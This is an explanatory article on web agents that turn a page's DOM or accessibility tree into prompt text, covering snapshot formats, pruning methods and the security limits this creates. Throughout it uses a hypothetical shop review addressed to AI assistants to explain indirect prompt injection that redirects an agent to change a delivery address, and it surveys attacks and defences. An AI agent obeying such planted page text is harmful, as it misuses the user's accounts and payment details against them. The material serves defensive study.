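# Web agents that read the DOM, and the security limits of using page content as task context

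## Web pages, browsing agents and prompt injection

A web agent is a program in which a large language model operates a web browser for a user. The user describes a task, such as booking a hotel or filling in a form, in ordinary language, and the agent opens pages, clicks and types until it has finished. Several companies released browsers with a built-in agent in 2025, and others added agents to existing browsers. To choose each step, the model needs a description of the current page. Many agents produce one from the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's live tree of a page's elements, attributes and text. They turn the tree into text and put it in the model's prompt beside the user's request.

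This creates a security problem because a site's operator writes only part of what appears on its pages. Customers, advertisers and outside companies write the rest, and all of it may end up in the agent's prompt. Anyone who can add text to a page can therefore try to direct an agent that reads it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy headphones from a shop's page. The page contains a product heading, a price, a Buy button, a payment card saved from an earlier order, and a customer review. Most of the review is about the headphones, but in one sentence the reviewer asks any AI assistant that reads the page to change the delivery address. The shop's owner did not write that sentence, and the user has probably never seen it.

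### What a page consists of and who writes it

The shop's server sends the browser a file in HTML, the markup language of the web. MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, part of a reference work for web developers, explains that the browser parses the file, builds a tree of nodes from it and uses the tree to display the page. The heading, price, button and review each become an element in the tree, and the words of the review become a text node inside its element. Scripts, small programs that the browser runs as part of the page, can add, change or delete nodes at any time, so the DOM that an agent reads may differ a good deal from the file the server sent.

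Browsers derive a second, smaller tree from the DOM for screen readers and other assistive software. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, each object in this tree has a name, description, role and state, and the tree often records what a person can do with the element. The Buy button would have the role "button" and the name "Buy". Some agents read this tree instead of the DOM or alongside it.

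On the headphone page, the operator wrote the heading, the price and the button, and a customer wrote the review. Most real pages have more than two authors. *Third Parties*, a chapter in the 2025 edition of the Web Almanac, a yearly survey of the web, defines a third party as any outside site from which a page loads content, such as an advertising network, analytics service, payment form or video player. At least 90% of pages used one or more. Among the 1,000 most visited sites, the median page made 129 requests to third parties when opened on a desktop computer, compared with 83 across all sites. These figures are lower bounds because some outside companies route their traffic through the site's own address, where the survey could not distinguish it from the site's own traffic.

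Operators do not choose all of these parties. A script from one company can load a script from a second, which loads a third. The Web Almanac found that such chains had a median depth of three, and the longest reached 2,285. An operator may therefore not know who supplied a sentence on its own page. For an agent's security, the useful category is therefore untrusted content, which is page content that neither the user nor the site's operator vouches for. The usual examples are reviews, forum posts and advertisements.

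### Origins and the same-origin policy

Browsers have defended against malicious authors for decades, mainly by dividing the web by address. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. Two pages at https://shop.example share an origin. A page at https://bank.example has a different one, and so does http://shop.example, because its scheme is different.

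The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops code from one origin reading or changing another origin's content. *Same Origin Policy*, a wiki page from W3C, the web's main standards body, describes the aim as letting people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. A session is the period after a login during which a site recognises the browser as a particular customer's. If someone has a bank account open in one tab and a dubious page in another, the dubious page's scripts cannot read the balance. The policy generally allows one origin to send information to another, because banning this would also rule out links between sites.

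None of this separates authors within one origin. Barth gives the example of a university where every student's home page is under the same host name, so the students share an origin whether or not they trust each other. Similarly, a script from another company runs with the full privileges of the page that includes it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) measured one consequence on 1,270 real webpages by recording which script had created or modified each element. The browser's own records attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself.

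The review on the headphone page also sits inside the shop's origin, but a separate protection keeps it harmless in an ordinary browser. Barth distinguishes content that carries its origin's authority, such as scripts, from passive content, such as images, which has no access to anything. Sites that publish text from users try to keep it passive by removing any markup that a browser might run as code. If a site fails to do this, it has a vulnerability called cross-site scripting, which lets a stranger's code run with the site's privileges. The sentence about the delivery address contains no code, so it passes every such filter and the browser only displays it.

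An agent changes that, since a model may act on the sentence's meaning. Barth warned designers against new browser features that grant authority to content that sites had been serving safely without it. He had file types in mind, but the warning also fits language models.

### The agent's loop

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary code around the model. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle that agents share even when they are built very differently. The cycle runs as follows, with the harness's share of the work spelled out.

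1. The harness takes a snapshot of the current page, as text, as an image or as both.
2. The harness builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, a history of earlier steps, and the snapshot. Everything in that prompt is the task context.
3. The model replies with an action. In a text snapshot each element carries an identifier, so the reply can be as short as "click" and a number. With an image, the model gives the position on the screen instead.
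4. The harness carries out the action in the browser, the page changes, and the cycle starts again with a new snapshot.

In the shop, the first snapshot might list the heading, the price, the review and the Buy button, numbered 14. If all goes well, the model outputs a command to click 14, the harness carries it out, and the next snapshot shows a checkout page with the saved card. A purchase like this takes a few turns.

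The review has been in the task context since the first step. If the model follows the reviewer's sentence as well as the user's request, its next action may be to open the account settings and type in a new address. Unless its developers have added a check, the harness carries out that edit just as it carries out the click on Buy. The shop's server receives an ordinary request from a logged-in customer's browser. The same-origin policy doesn't block the edit either, because every step took place on the shop's own site.

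### Kinds of product

How much damage a misled agent can do depends heavily on which browser it controls and whose logins that browser holds. Some agents are built into AI browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and The Browser Company's Dia. Google has added an agent, Gemini in Chrome, to its existing browser. Other agents are extensions that the user adds to a browser, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Programmers can also build their own agents with open-source frameworks such as Browser Use, which controls a standard browser from outside through automation software.

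Shapira and colleagues sort agents by what they can reach. An extension works in the user's everyday browser, with its open tabs and active sessions. A framework that launches a fresh browser on the user's computer starts without cookies or saved passwords, though the user can log in during the task. It can also reach the computer's files. A remote agent runs on the provider's machines, away from the user's everyday browser and files. Even so, OpenAI's Operator, one of the agents they tested, let users enter credentials during a session and could keep them for later ones.

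The convenience of using existing logins is a selling point. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, an August 2026 announcement, presents the extension as a way to reach internal dashboards and older systems that have no other connection to the model. The extension reads the page, types, clicks and fills in forms with the user's existing logins. It can now act without the user approving every action. A safety classifier, a program that judges whether an action is safe and matches the request, checks each one first. Anthropic still advises in its help pages against using the extension on sensitive sites, and suggests a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. For the headphone buyer, a profile without the shop login would keep the saved card out of the agent's reach, so the agent could not pay with it.

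### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the earliest form, a user types text that overrides the developer's instructions, for example to get around a content restriction or make a chatbot reveal its system prompt. The user is the attacker, and the developer usually has the most to lose.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that someone other than the user could attack a model. Developers had begun to connect models to search engines, email and documents, and the models received text from those sources in the same prompt as their instructions. An outsider without access to a model could therefore try to change what it did by planting text where it was likely to retrieve it. They named this attack indirect prompt injection.

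In one case, Greshake and colleagues studied a direct forerunner of today's browser agents, a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser where the Bing chatbot could read the current page and, for instance, summarise it. They found that instructions written on the page affected the chatbot even when the user couldn't see them. They expected the danger to grow as models gained tools and worked with less supervision. They also thought the attack would appeal to criminals because it takes little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model.

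Attacking a web agent also requires little access. Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker who can post a comment or review, buy an advertisement, or edit a shared document, but cannot run code on the user's machine, hijack a session, or see the model's reasoning. The reviewer in the headphone shop only needs to post a review.

### Attack success and task completion

Researchers who test agents against prompt injection mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate depends on how the test defines that goal. In the headphone shop, one tester might count an attack as successful once the model proposes to edit the address, and another only once the shop has stored the new address. The second tester will report a lower rate for the same agent.

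The other figure is the task completion rate, the share of the user's tasks that the agent finishes correctly. An attack success rate means little without it, since an agent that refuses to open any page has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. Another agent might delete all reviews from the snapshot before passing it to the model. This would protect the delivery address from the reviewer and still let the purchase go through, but the agent would have no reviews to draw on if the user asked whether buyers find the headphones comfortable. A low attack success rate can also come from incompetence, because an agent that gets lost in the account settings can't complete the attacker's task or the user's.

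The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome* reported Anthropic's first figures for the extension, from the August 2025 pilot, in which new safeguards cut the company's measured attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. The extension also blocked financial sites, among others, by default, so it could not help users with a bank's website at all. The attack success rate does not account for tasks lost in this way.

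Iqbal reports both the benefits and the drawbacks of his own defence, a system called INTACT that shows the model one page element at a time. On 1,091 real pages with injected attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got through INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The isolation disrupted functionality on 3.7% of tasks and made planning slower and more expensive. The 12.8% is not comparable with Anthropic's 11.2%, because the attacks and pages were different, and an attack that got through INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent, which the user could refuse.

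## How a page is turned into a prompt

A browser stores a page as a tree, but a language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. At every step of the agent's loop, the harness has to convert the tree into text. The text must be short enough for the model to process, and it must let the harness match the model's reply to a particular button.

Harnesses do this in different ways but in roughly the same order. They capture the page, choose which nodes to keep, number the elements on which the agent can act, write the result as text and put it in the prompt. Once the model has replied, they look up the element it named. A much simplified version of the headphone shop's HTML might look like this, with a placeholder in brackets for the sentence that the reviewer addressed to AI assistants:

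```html
<main class="product">
  <h1>Studio headphones</h1>
  <p class="price">£60.00</p>
  <!-- customer reviews -->
  <div class="review">
    <p>Comfortable on long flights. [sentence to AI assistants]</p>
  </div>
  <p>Card ending 2210</p>
  <button id="buy" class="btn btn-large">Buy</button>
</main>
```

### From the live page to a snapshot

The harness captures the DOM after the page's scripts have run, since a script may add content such as reviews some time after the page opens. The timing can be difficult to get right. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of a commercial agent by the founder of the company behind it, describes a wait command that lets the agent pause until a loading spinner disappears or certain text appears.

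The harness then selects what to keep. BrowserGym, a framework for running and comparing web agents, uses the accessibility tree. According to *Region4Web* (2026), it obtains the tree through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface that lets outside programs inspect and control the browser. It drops nodes without accessible content. It also removes generic wrapper elements that have no properties of their own, so items that the page's developer grouped together appear as one flat list. *WebArena* (2023), the source of a widely used set of test websites, lets researchers choose between raw HTML, a screenshot and the accessibility tree. They can also limit the snapshot to the part of the page in view.

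In the style of WebArena's accessibility tree, the relevant part of the shop's page becomes:

```
[10]: heading 'Studio headphones'
[11]: StaticText '£60.00'
[12]: StaticText 'Comfortable on long flights. [sentence to AI assistants]'
[13]: StaticText 'Card ending 2210'
[14]: button 'Buy'
```

The review and the Buy button now each consist of a number, a role and a quoted string. The roles distinguish a button from plain text, but nothing in line 12 shows that a customer wrote it. The HTML had two hints, the class name "review" and the developer's comment. The conversion removed both, so a model can't use them when it has to decide whose words to act on.

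Playwright MCP, Microsoft's connector between language models and its browser-automation software Playwright, often merges several page elements into one line of its snapshot, so a single line can contain text from two authors. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) give an example from a shop page where the operator's label "Latest review:" and the customer's words end up in the same paragraph. The researchers had to modify Playwright itself to track which words came from which element.

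### Snapshot formats

The table below shows the Buy button and the review in five formats. The cleaned HTML is what a harness would produce by removing comments, wrappers and class names. Cleaners differ in how much they remove.

| Format | Buy button | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | `<button id="buy" class="btn btn-large">Buy</button>` | `<div class="review"><p>Comfortable…</p></div>` |
| Cleaned HTML | `<button id="buy">Buy</button>` | `<p>Comfortable…</p>` |
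| Accessibility tree, WebArena style | `[14]: button 'Buy'` | `[12]: StaticText 'Comfortable…'` |
| Indexed list of controls | `[0] BUTTON "Buy"` | no line |
| Playwright MCP snapshot | `- button "Buy" [ref=e14]` | `- paragraph "Comfortable…" [ref=e12]` |

Developers make different choices even within one format. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) prints the same shop-administration page as a "rich" and a "simple" accessibility tree. The rich one includes headings, plain text and details such as whether a button opens a menu. The simple one is close to a list of links and buttons, and it omits the label "Scope:" in front of one of the buttons. Some of the omitted text is repetition. A labelled button in an accessibility tree often has a child node with the same label, and *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) uses a fixed rule to delete such duplicates. The rule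 exempts paragraphs and other prose, so the headphone review would stay.

The indexed list is associated with Browser Use. In *Beyond Pixels*, Schiepanski and Piël (2025) built a version modelled on that framework, with an index, an element type and a text on each line. Their list contains only interactive elements, so it would omit a review in plain text. If a shop made each review's title a link, however, customers' words would still appear in the list as link text. Browser Use's own code may also include more than interactive elements. A copy on Glama, a directory of software for AI agents, keeps an element's accessible name by default, and according to a note in the code, this name holds the text itself when the element is plain text.

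#### Hidden text and comments

Raw HTML contains whatever is in the DOM, including comments and text in elements that the page never displays. An accessibility tree has no comments, and browsers generally leave out of it any elements that the page's styling removes from display. But they ignore colour, so white text on a white background stays in the tree even though nobody viewing the page can read it.

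Developers can also change what goes into the tree with ARIA attributes, which are HTML attributes that describe elements to screen readers. Vardanyan reproduces the HTML of a form field for a weight in kilograms. Its developer gave the asterisk beside the field the ARIA label "Required question" and marked the words "Your answer" as hidden from assistive software. The resulting snapshot includes "Required question" in the field's name and omits "Your answer". A snapshot can therefore leave out some of the text a user sees and include text that isn't on the screen.

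#### Alt text and labels

Alternative text, or alt text, describes an image for people who cannot see it. Raw HTML includes it, and an accessibility tree normally uses it as the image's name. The Browser Use code on Glama also keeps it by default, along with ARIA labels, titles (which usually appear only when the mouse rests on an element) and placeholders, the grey hints inside empty form fields. When an image or link has no accessible name, *Region4Web* goes back to the DOM and adds the address of the image file or the link's destination.

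#### Frames

A frame, or iframe, is a window inside a page that displays another page, often an advertisement or a payment form. Schiepanski and Piël note that their DOM snapshots lack the contents of frames from a different origin, because browsers restrict access to the DOM of those frames. A screenshot shows whatever part of the frame is visible. Tools that control the browser from outside can also capture text from these frames. In tests by Zverev and colleagues, text from third-party frames reached agents through Playwright snapshots. The choice of snapshot software can therefore affect whether an advertiser's text ends up in the prompt.

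DOM snapshots and accessibility trees also miss content that a script paints directly onto a canvas. Vardanyan names Google Sheets, Figma and Canva as products that rely heavily on canvas. His agent normally works from the accessibility tree and requests a screenshot when the tree is not enough.

### The snapshot's place in the prompt

Developers put the snapshot in different parts of the prompt. In Schiepanski and Piël's template, the system prompt describes the agent's job, the snapshot format and the form of the answer. The task and the snapshot follow as two user inputs, although on a real page the user has written only the task. Vardanyan's agent puts the latest snapshot in the system prompt, beside the developer's instructions. Playwright MCP returns the snapshot as the result of a tool call, which is a command that the model issues and the harness carries out.

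In the first of these arrangements, the prompt for the headphone purchase would begin with the developer's instructions on how to name an element. The request to buy the headphones would come next, perhaps with a note that the agent has already opened the product page. Lines 10 to 14 would follow. A suitable reply would be `click(14)`.

Harnesses also differ in how long they keep old snapshots. Vardanyan reports that standard setups with Playwright MCP keep all of them, so a task of 20 actions uses more than 200,000 tokens if each snapshot has 10,000. His agent keeps only the newest snapshot and a log in which the model summarises what it has done. After 15 actions, its prompt had about 12,600 tokens, compared with over 43,000 when he kept the full history. In the shop, a full history would leave the review in the prompt after the agent had moved on to the checkout page. Keeping only the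 newest snapshot would remove the review, except for anything the model had copied into the log.

Including page snapshots from earlier steps in the prompt helps the agent somewhat. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. The model completed 58.8% of the tasks with accessibility trees from up to nine earlier steps, compared with 55.8% without any, but the average input grew from 6,720 to 39,011 tokens. When the researchers included only the changes from one snapshot to the next, the model did equally well with 13,670 tokens.

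### From the model's reply to a click

While writing the snapshot, the harness also builds a table that links each identifier to a live node in the DOM. If the model replies with `click(14)`, the harness finds the node linked to 14 and clicks it. To type into a field, the model replies with both the identifier and the text.

This saves the model from describing the button's position in the tree, but the page may change between the snapshot and the click. In Vardanyan's example, a Cancel button has the number 10. After an update, a Delete button may have that number, and an agent working from the old snapshot would delete something by mistake. His harness therefore adds the snapshot's version to each identifier, such as 1:10 for element 10 in snapshot 1, and rejects commands whose version is out of date. *Region4Web* instead uses identifiers that stay the same while the page changes, such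 as the browser's internal number for each node.

Other commands fail for simpler reasons. Enomoto and colleagues counted cases in which the model named an element that did not exist, tried to use one that was hidden or disabled, or clicked a button covered by something else. Harnesses usually report such errors to the model so it can try another way.

### Page length and the first attempts to reduce it

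*Prune4Web* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the DOM of a typical modern page at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The raw DOMs that Schiepanski and Piël collected were larger, averaging about 140,000 tokens, and the largest 5% exceeded 498,000. Much of the markup is of no use to an agent. *Affordance Representation and Recognition for Autonomous Agents* (Gidey, Huber and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which scripts, styling, trackers and similar markup often made up 80–90% of the tokens in raw HTML.

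*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) reports that accessibility trees are about ten times smaller than the DOM but often still run to tens of thousands of tokens. Enomoto and colleagues measured a similar ratio on WorkArena, where GPT-5.1 received 56,653 tokens per step with HTML and 6,720 with the accessibility tree. The form field in Vardanyan's example takes more than 100 lines in HTML and two in the tree.

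Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, and the windows of early models were too small for many pages. The simplest solution is to cut off the end of the page. According to Kerboua and colleagues, BrowserGym's standard agent does this when a snapshot is too long. On the shop's page above, this would remove the Buy button first.

The agent built for Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks, used a separate language model to rank page elements by relevance to the task and passed only the highest-ranking ones to the main model. Kerboua and colleagues note that such rankers often perform poorly on tasks unlike those in their training data.

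Vardanyan also uses a second, cheaper model, but does not train it for the job. This model receives the whole snapshot and the history, and returns the ranges of lines to show the main model. Its instructions are to keep every form and button but only the first five items of a repetitive list. A note marks where lines are missing, and the main model can request them. On one long task, this cut the cost of running the agent by 57%, but the agent made 34% more tool calls because it sometimes had to request missing lines. FocusAgent selects lines in a similar way, partly to protect against prompt injection.

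### Prune4Web's scoring programs

Prune4Web is a three-stage process in which a language model writes the settings for a small program that searches the DOM, so no model has to read the full page.

1. A planner looks at a screenshot and the user's task, and states the next sub-task, such as "click the Buy button". It doesn't see the HTML.
2. A filter model turns the sub-task into keywords with weights. These go into a fixed Python template, which scores all candidate elements and keeps the best 20 by default.
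3. A third model, the grounder, chooses an element from this shortlist.

The score of an element is a sum over its texts and attributes and over all keywords that match them:

$$S = \sum w \times \alpha \times \beta$$

Here *w* is the keyword's weight and α is the quality of the match. An exact match scores highest, followed by a phrase, a single word and an approximate match. The factor β depends on where the match occurs. Visible text counts for more than attributes such as ARIA labels, which count for more than class names and ids. With the keyword "buy", the Buy button would get the full value for an exact match in visible text. A link with the text "Buy now, pay later" would score lower because only one of its words matches.

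Before any scoring, a set of rules reduces the page to its interactive elements and attaches the important parts of the remaining text to the nearest one as context. The simplified shop page has only one interactive element, the Buy button, so the review could reach the grounder as a description of the button the agent is looking for.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method cuts the number of candidate elements by a factor of 25 to 50 and raises grounding accuracy, the share of cases in which the model chooses the right element, from 46.8% to 88.28%. They measured accuracy on recorded pages and supplied the correct sub-task each time. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would complete a whole purchase, which also requires the planner to be right at every step.

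### D2Snap

Schiepanski and Piël's D2Snap algorithm shrinks the whole DOM without choosing elements for a particular task. They compare it to reducing the resolution of a photograph. The output is still a valid DOM, and three parameters between 0 and 1 control how much of the original is removed.

The first, $r_e$, reduces the nesting of elements. If a tree has height *h*, D2Snap aims for a height of

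$$\max(1, \lceil h \times (1 - r_e) \rceil)$$

so that a tree of 20 levels at $r_e = 0.9$ shrinks to two. It does this by replacing wrapper elements with their contents. Buttons and other elements on which the agent can act always stay, and headings and similar formatting become Markdown, a plain-text notation that takes up fewer tokens than HTML.

The second parameter, $r_a$, is the score below which D2Snap deletes an HTML attribute. Schiepanski and Piël asked GPT-4o to score each attribute by its importance to the user interface, adjusted for how common it is. Link addresses scored 0.91, class names 0.77, ARIA attributes 0.62 and alt text 0.46, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps them all. The `hidden` attribute, which stops an element from being displayed, scored 0.28 and is deleted. D2Snap has no step for removing hidden elements, so their text can reach the model without the attribute that marked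 it as hidden. Removing these elements before running D2Snap would avoid this, and Schiepanski and Piël suggest doing so for a related problem.

The third parameter, $r_t$, sets the share of sentences that D2Snap deletes from each piece of text. An algorithm called TextRank ranks the sentences by how central they are to the text, and D2Snap deletes the lowest-ranking ones but always keeps at least one. At $r_t = 0.6$, it would keep two sentences of a five-sentence review. It would keep one sentence of the two-sentence headphone review, which could be the remark about long flights or the sentence addressed to AI assistants.

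#### The test on 52 snapshots

To test the algorithm, Schiepanski and Piël had a person solve 18 tasks on real websites and recorded the page before each input, which gave 52 snapshots. Two software engineers marked the elements that would advance the task. GPT-4o then received each page in several formats and had to name all the elements needed for the next step. The baseline was a screenshot with numbered boxes around the controls, plus an indexed list of those controls.

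| Format | Average tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 139,780 | 42% |
| D2Snap, main setting (0.9, 0.3, 0.6) | 21,130 | 73% |
| HTML flattened to Markdown, controls kept | 5,240 | 46% |
| Annotated screenshot with list | 3,780 | 67% |
| The list without the screenshot | 1,460 | 62% |
| Plain screenshot | 2,290 | 2% |

The raw DOMs exceeded GPT-4o's 128,000-token window in 42% of cases. Every snapshot made with D2Snap's main setting fit, taking up 16.5% of the window on average. D2Snap's lead of about six percentage points over annotated screenshots was not statistically significant (p = 0.47), and with so few pages the true difference could lie anywhere from 14 points in favour of the screenshots to 26 in favour of D2Snap. Schiepanski and Piël also chose the main setting after seeing the results, from four tied for the highest success rate. The test supports the claim that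 a shortened DOM can work about as well as an annotated screenshot, but not that it works better.

The result for flattened text is clearer. Removing nesting and attributes lowered success by 27 points compared with the main setting (p = 0.002). Length alone cannot explain the drop, because the indexed list was even shorter and reached 62%. Part of the reason may be that the model had to write a CSS selector to choose an element on the flattened page, whereas it could give a number with the list. A CSS selector identifies an element by features such as its id, class or position, and flattening had removed most of these.

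Attributes were also the most valuable part of the page when Schiepanski and Piël varied one parameter at a time. They started with all three parameters at 0.3 and raised each in turn to 0.9. For attributes, this cut the size by about half and lowered success from 71% to 67%. Removing most of the nesting cut the size by 18% without lowering success, and shortening text barely changed either. The finding about text applies only to tasks like these, in which the model had to find the right thing to click, not to questions about the text itself.

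### Stronger models and longer pages

More recent models can make better use of long pages. Enomoto and colleagues tested models on 330 WorkArena tasks and found that GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% with the accessibility tree and 73.3% with HTML. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 52.4% to 67.0% with HTML. Most of the weaker models did worse with HTML. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 46.4% to 27.6% and more often named elements that did not exist.

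The HTML in this test included layout information that the accessibility tree lacked, such as which of two overlapping elements is on top. Enomoto and colleagues think the stronger models used this information to avoid clicking on covered buttons, an error that was rarer with HTML. They also tested whether the notation alone explained the difference by writing both versions in the same format, either with tags or with indentation. For GPT-5.1 and the other models they checked, results for the two versions still differed in the same direction.

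HTML helped mainly with filtering and sorting lists and with reading charts, and it made most models worse at filling in forms. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's performance on catalogue orders, the closest equivalent to buying headphones, even though the model had to process more than eight times as many tokens per step with HTML.

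## Why page text can redirect the agent

Once the harness has put the review and the user's request into one prompt, the reviewer has a way of influencing what the agent does. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The agent must read the page to act on it.
2. Pages contain text by people the user has no reason to trust.
3. The snapshot puts that text in the same sequence as the user's request, with no mark of authorship that the model reliably respects.
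4. The model's choice of action depends on the whole sequence.
5. The agent acts with the user's accounts.

If all five hold, anyone who can write on the page can influence what the agent does with the user's authority. The argument does not establish how often an attack will work, which varies with the model and the wording.

Each family of defences is meant to weaken one of the premises. Having the agent read less of the page keeps some strangers' text out of the prompt, which weakens premise 2. Separating text by author is meant to supply the missing mark in premise 3. Training and filters are meant to weaken premise 4 by making injected text less likely to affect the model's choice. Limiting the agent's actions reduces the authority in premise 5.

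### Reading the page (premise 1)

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, argue that an agent doesn't have to read pages while it decides what to do. In their design, a model writes a complete program for the task before it sees any content from the site, and ordinary code then runs it. To buy headphones, the program might search the catalogue, filter by price and add the best-rated pair to the basket. Instead of clicking on page elements, it would call the site's API, a set of functions provided for other software. Reviews could still change a value inside the program, such as a rating, but they could not add a step. Piet and colleagues judged that 81% of WebArena tasks could run as fixed programs, with no language model involved after the program was written.

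That figure depends on every site offering a complete, documented set of functions, and Piet and colleagues did not measure how well a working agent performs. Most sites have no such interface or cover only part of what a visitor can do. In an ordinary browser, the agent has actions like "click", which may open a product on one page and submit a purchase on another. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) introduces Baya, an agent of this kind, and describes the same obstacle: the agent must know before it starts which operations exist and what they mean. Baya is for tasks whose steps are clear in advance. Premise 1 therefore holds for most agents in use now, though not for every agent that could be built.

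An API alone would not protect an agent that still chooses its steps one at a time. Piet and colleagues describe an agent that is asked only to summarise reviews. It fetches them through a trustworthy function, reads an attacker's instruction among them and then calls another trustworthy function to add an item to the basket. Screenshots don't remove the problem either. Shapira and colleagues note that planted text can reach agents that read the page as an image, and that attackers can also put words into pictures.

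### Text by strangers (premise 2)

Piet and colleagues treat site owners as trusted because an owner who attacked its own customers would damage its reputation, but this is no reason to trust everyone who writes on the owner's site. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts page content into four sources: the site's developers, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers. On a marketplace, even the product description comes from someone who wants to make a sale. A reputable shop that moderates its reviews can reduce the amount of hostile text but can't guarantee that a given page has none.

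The harness could also leave out everything that strangers wrote, which works for a user who has already chosen the headphones. But the user in Villa and colleagues' example wants the best-reviewed item in a shop, so the agent needs to read the reviews, which are untrusted content.

### Marks of authorship (premise 3)

Developers divide prompts into roles, with markers that show where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool result begins. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which every instruction has an authority level. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives the usual order as system instructions first, then the user's, then any in third-party content. If a model followed this order perfectly, a command in a page snapshot that arrives as tool output would have no effect.

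One weakness is that the marker covers the whole snapshot. The shop's heading, its delivery terms and the customer's review all have the same rank, so the marker can't help the model tell the operator's words from the reviewer's. Some harnesses also rank the snapshot too high. Vardanyan's agent, for instance, puts it in the system prompt.

There is also evidence that models don't track the markers reliably. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical web texts in the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its replies and tool output. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the texts were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

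The researchers applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% without any markers. When the researchers put the entire conversation inside user markers, it was 85%, and the probability of user text was only 2%. The style of the passages outweighed the markers. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in the case closest to a web page, where text that sounded like a user's message but carried tool-output markers still registered mainly as user text.

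To test whether style was the cause, researchers rewrote the fake reasoning from their attacks to make the same argument in a different style. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Probes require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely release for their commercial models. For those models, the evidence comes from how they respond to attacks.

### Dependence on the whole prompt (premise 4)

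A language model computes each new token from the text before it, so everything in the prompt can affect its choice. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists three ways injected text can affect an agent's actions: by changing which tool the model selects, what values it supplies, and how it interprets earlier results. In the shop, the model might open the account settings instead of the checkout, type the wrong address, or misread an error message as confirmation of the order.

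A critic could object that a model can use a text without obeying it. If the user wants comfortable headphones, the agent should consider what customers say about comfort, but not follow instructions that a customer addresses to AI assistants. In the terms of *On Task, Off Track*, untrusted content can supply information and guidance for the task, but cannot authorise a departure from the user's request. Developers try to teach models this difference, and premise 4 supports the conclusion only as long as models learn it imperfectly.

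Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that telling commands from information will not be enough to prevent these attacks. Some information should change what the agent does, but the agent can't always check whether it is true. In their example, an email contains a request for a travel refund and a claim that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the request only if the claim is true. A filter that looks for commands would not catch a false claim of approval, because the claim contains no command.

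They also tested this with 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which claimed prior authorisation in only one version. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's filter for prompt injections, performed at or near chance in telling them apart. Such filters learn to detect the typical wording of an injection, which neither kind of email contained. The test shows a gap in what the filters cover but provides little evidence about how well they do their usual job.

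Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support the argument with a proof, which is easiest to follow with a case from the shop. Suppose the page contains a notice that the courier has stopped delivering to the user's street and now takes parcels to a collection point. The shop may have posted the notice, or a dishonest seller may have invented it. If the agent has no way to check, it has the same information in both cases, and the probability *p* that it changes the delivery must also be the same:

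$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = p, \qquad P(\text{genuine change blocked}) = 1 - p$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so any policy that lowers one raises the other. An agent can escape this tradeoff by asking the user or looking up the order with the courier, which lets it distinguish the two cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof does not establish that indistinguishable cases will always exist, but they expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision. Better training may stop a model from obeying a reviewer, but it can't establish whether the courier still delivers to the street.

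### The user's accounts (premise 5)

Users can make premise 5 false by not logging in. According to The Decoder, OpenAI recommends its agent's logged-out mode whenever the task allows it. Without a login, the reviewer's sentence about the delivery address would have little effect because the agent would have no account settings to change. But people want agents to buy things and answer messages, which usually requires an account. An agent without one could still recommend the wrong headphones, and if it runs on the user's computer, it may be able to reach the user's files.

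In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C repeats a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. After reading the review, the agent could do only what the reviewer could do, so it could not pay with the user's card. For the agent to complete the purchase under this rule, a developer would need to keep the reviews away from the model that places the order.

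### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program whose authority is misused by someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 essay about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records.

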